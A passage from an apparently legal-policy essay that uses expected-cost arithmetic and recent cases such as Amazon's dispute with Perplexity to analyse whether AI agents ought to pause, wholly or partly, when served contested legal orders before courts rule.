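This complicates the proposal to let courts decide, because the AI has to estimate who is right before it can choose what to do while it waits. But the estimate can be rough. If the AI expects a ruling in 17.5 hours, it only needs to know whether p is above 13%. A developer could also set p in advance for different kinds of orders, with a high value for a signed order from an agency with the power to stop the activity and a low value for an email from a stranger.

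An order can be invalid for a technical reason and still prevent a loss that the law forbids. The Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders because the detainees had sued in the wrong court, but it agreed that they had a right to notice. For this calculation, p should therefore be the chance that the order protects someone's rights, even if the wrong person or court issued it.

The hourly harms may be easier to estimate, because people's behavior gives some evidence of them. Frank in effect inferred that c was small for xAI when he wrote that its failure to act sooner "strongly suggests a lack of irreparable harm", in a passage quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office.

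#### Pausing for a limited time, or pausing one step

The AI usually won't know T in advance. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a ruling in 10 hours and a 10% chance that it takes 17 days, for an average wait of about 50 hours. Pausing until the ruling has an expected cost of about $398,000, and continuing from the start costs about $300,000. But if the AI pauses for 10 hours and continues only if there is no ruling by then, the expected cost falls to about $180,000. A time-limited pause protects against the early loss in the likely case that the court is fast, without the expense of waiting for a slow one. However, a bank that wanted its agent running again would have a reason to stall until the 10 hours had passed.

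Some agents can also pause only the irreversible step. The bank's agent could keep copying accounts but leave the old records in place. Suppose this costs $1,000 an hour if the order is invalid, mainly because the bank must run two systems for longer. If the order is valid, the copying still does $10,000 of harm an hour, but L never happens. The expected cost is $2,800 an hour, or $134,400 over two days, less than half the cost of either pausing or continuing everything. This is probably the bank's best default, but it is available only if someone designed the agent to keep the two steps separate.

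### Are courts too slow to settle these conflicts?

A critic could argue from the numbers above that courts can't settle conflicts over AI agents. An agent working at the July pace could take about 1,400 actions before even the first TRO in J.G.G., and far more before most of the other rulings. By the time a judge decides who had authority over the agent, the work may be finished, and the ruling would only determine who pays for it.

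A court doesn't have to match an agent's speed if the agent can be paused, because a paused agent takes no actions. Once paused, an agent that moved 100,000 accounts an hour would be no harder for a judge to deal with than one that moved 10,000. The time pressure on the court then comes from the harm the pause causes, which grows the longer it lasts and depends on who needs the work done.

However, the pause can't start until someone orders it. Hugging Face spent days finding out whose agents had attacked it, and a rule requiring agents to pause during a dispute would have done nothing in that time. The critic is right about such cases, though a faster judge wouldn't have helped either.

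#### When a pause does the damage

Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. An agent controlling a hospital patient's medication could kill the patient by stopping, and one halfway through rewriting a database could leave the database unusable.

Including a one-time loss from a wrongful pause can change which option is cheaper, even if the loss isn't large. In the original example, an 80% chance of losing $250,000 if the AI pauses adds $200,000 to the expected cost of pausing. Although the loss is only a quarter of L, this cancels the whole advantage of pausing and makes continuing cheaper from the first hour.

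If the two sides have equal one-time losses and equal hourly losses, the length of the wait, T, again cancels out. The AI should then pause only if the order is more likely than not to be valid, so it has to make much the same judgment it was supposed to leave to the court.

Both sides can plausibly claim irreversible harm. Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that the government's ban could lead customers to cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but the judges worried more about interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

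In disputes like these, an agent should at least move to the nearest safe stopping point, if it has one, before it waits. The hospital's agent may not have one, so the hospital would need a person or another system ready to take over before it deployed the agent. Without that backup, requiring the agent to pause would be reckless.

#### Who benefits from a pause

A rule that agents always pause would also give a lot of power to anyone who objects. Amazon sent its formal demand to Perplexity on October 31, 2025. If Perplexity's agent had stayed off Amazon's site from then until the appeals court ruled, users would have lost the service there for 277 days over claims the court thought would probably fail. The court also said an injunction would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and restrict the development of a new technology, according to Retail Insight Network.

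Amazon may still have a good claim on other grounds, since Wilson Sonsini notes that the court did not rule out theories such as trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property). But under a pause rule, Amazon would already have had what it wanted, so it would have had little reason to test any of its claims and could have left it to Perplexity to sue.

Letting an agent keep running by default instead favors whoever is already running it, and Perplexity benefited from that default for those nine months.

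Even a message that is almost certainly fake can justify a short pause. If there is a 1% chance that the order is valid and the other values stay the same, pausing for up to about an hour has a lower expected loss than not pausing, and that is long enough to check with the regulator by phone. But if every new message started another hour, a prankster could keep the agent stopped all day with 24 emails. The agent should therefore check who sent an order before it pauses a second time for the same dispute.

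People who depend on the agent may also have no say. In Doe's case, the man who lost access to ChatGPT was not a party, and The Volokh Conspiracy raises the question of whether a court could shut someone out of a Gmail account in the same way. A judge may at least notice that someone is missing from the hearing, but an automatic pause happens without one.

One remedy is to make the pause lapse unless the objector goes to court within a few hours and agrees to cover the cost of the pause if the objection is wrong. A company that would bear the harm from continuing and have to pay for a wrongful pause would weigh the same costs as the AI in the calculation, so it has a reason to object only when pausing would cost less overall than continuing.

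The security that applicants give for a TRO or preliminary injunction is supposed to work in roughly this way, but judges often set it too low to matter. Judge Lin required $100 from Anthropic, and Judge Chesney required nothing from Amazon. At $10,000 an hour, a 33-hour pause would require $330,000. The federal government is exempt from giving security, so this remedy wouldn't discourage a federal regulator from stopping the bank's agent without a good reason. For regulators, the deadline for going to court would have to be the main deterrent.
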